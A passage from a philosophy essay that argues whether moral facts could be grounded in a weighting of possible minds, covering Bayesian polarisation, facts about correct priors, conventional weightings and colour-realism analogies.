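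The theorem is also only about forecasts of the data, so two people could agree on every forecast and still disagree about what explains the data. It also doesn't prevent evidence from increasing disagreement. Danenberg (2025), in *Bayesian Polarization*, shows that public information can push people who update correctly towards opposite extremes on every issue, and that the polarisation can persist. Evidence that the issues are connected can have this effect. Suppose Ann and Bob both regard two claims as unrelated. Ann thinks the first is 80% likely and the second 60%, while Bob thinks the first is 40% likely and the second 20%. They then learn that the claims are either both true or both false. Ann becomes about 86% confident in each claim and Bob only about 14%. Neither has made a mistake, but they disagree more about both claims than before.

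Even so, scientists can often correct a bad prior with more data, but no further evidence would settle a disagreement about W and V. Two people could know exactly what every possible agent would do, and one could still give helpers 60% of the weight while the other gave them 40%.

### Facts about the right prior

The realist can go further and say that some priors are correct. A person who expects the sun to turn into a teapot tomorrow seems to be making a mistake, even if their beliefs are consistent and no evidence has yet refuted them. Perhaps there are facts about which prior a rational mind should start with, and perhaps the same facts determine how to weight possible minds. Dai compared moral facts to facts about which prior is correct.

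This suggestion is hard to refute, and it helps moral realism in general. If there are facts about what we ought to believe before we have evidence, we can't dismiss facts about what we ought to do merely because they would be strange.

It gives less support to an appeal to the majority of possible minds, because a weighting, unlike a prior, doesn't measure ignorance. We would need a further reason to give minds moral weight in proportion to how strongly we should expect to meet them. And if we can accept basic facts about which prior to have, we can also accept basic facts about cruelty. Cruelty would then be wrong whatever most possible minds would do, and what they would do would at best be evidence about morality. Treating the weighting as correct only because it leads to the right moral answers would bring back the problem from the *Euthyphro*.

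### Agreeing on a weighting

Even if no weighting is correct, people could agree to use one. They already agree on units of measurement, and the Standard Observer for colours is a convention about minds. If everyone used the same weighting W, they could leave out "relative to W", just as people in one town leave out the time zone. Their claims about most possible minds would still be true or false, and people could discover that they had been wrong.

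But changing a scale of measurement doesn't affect the thing we measure. McGinn agrees with Nozick that the number we give to a temperature reflects our choice of scale. Water freezes at 32 degrees Fahrenheit and 0 degrees Celsius, and nothing in nature makes one of those numbers right. Converting between the scales never changes which of two objects is hotter, but replacing one weighting of minds with another can change whether most of them help, and therefore which act is right.

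A convention also has limited authority over people who never accepted it. Caligula could understand our weighting, agree with our arithmetic and still ask why he should use the result. We might answer that the convention makes life better for nearly everyone. That is a good reason to adopt it, but in giving it we are already assuming that people's lives matter, and the convention was supposed to help establish what matters.

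### Fixing the weighting by our own standards

Another disadvantage of a convention is that morality changes whenever people revise it. We could avoid this by defining "right" by the weighting that our *actual* standards favour, and using that same weighting when we consider other possibilities. As with Bostrom's suggestion about the word "wrong", cruelty would then stay wrong even if people came to favour a weighting on which most minds were cruel.

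Allen explains why this doesn't give philosophers of colour what they want. A world could be exactly like ours except that people normally see things under orange sodium street lamps. If we define an object's real colour as the one it has in our normal lighting, people in that world can define it by theirs, and the two groups will end up with different real colours. They can also say that things would "really" have kept those colours even if daylight had been normal. Unless there is some further reason to prefer one kind of lighting, Allen thinks, "really" is only an honorific for whatever a group has agreed to prefer.

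The same could happen with minds. Suppose some aliens' standards favour a weighting on which 70% of agents ignore strangers. They could say that helping strangers isn't really right, and that it still wouldn't be if they all came to think like us. We could say the opposite just as confidently. Neither of us would be mistaken, because we would mean different things by "right".

Someone could accept this and still call the result moral realism in Sayre-McCord's sense, because our moral judgements would often be true. Their truth would also be stance-independent in one limited way, since a future change of opinion couldn't alter it, but it would still depend on the standards we have now. The original hope was that morality might be more than a peculiarity of one species, and a weighting chosen by human standards can't fulfil that hope, even if it covers every possible mind.

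It is also unclear what the count would add. If we can trust our standards to choose between weightings of all possible minds, we could presumably use them to decide directly whether to help a stranger. A defender can reply that we might choose a weighting for reasons unrelated to helping strangers, such as simplicity, and then learn something surprising from it. That is possible, but if the weighting turned out to favour cruelty, most of us would probably revise it before revising our view of cruelty.
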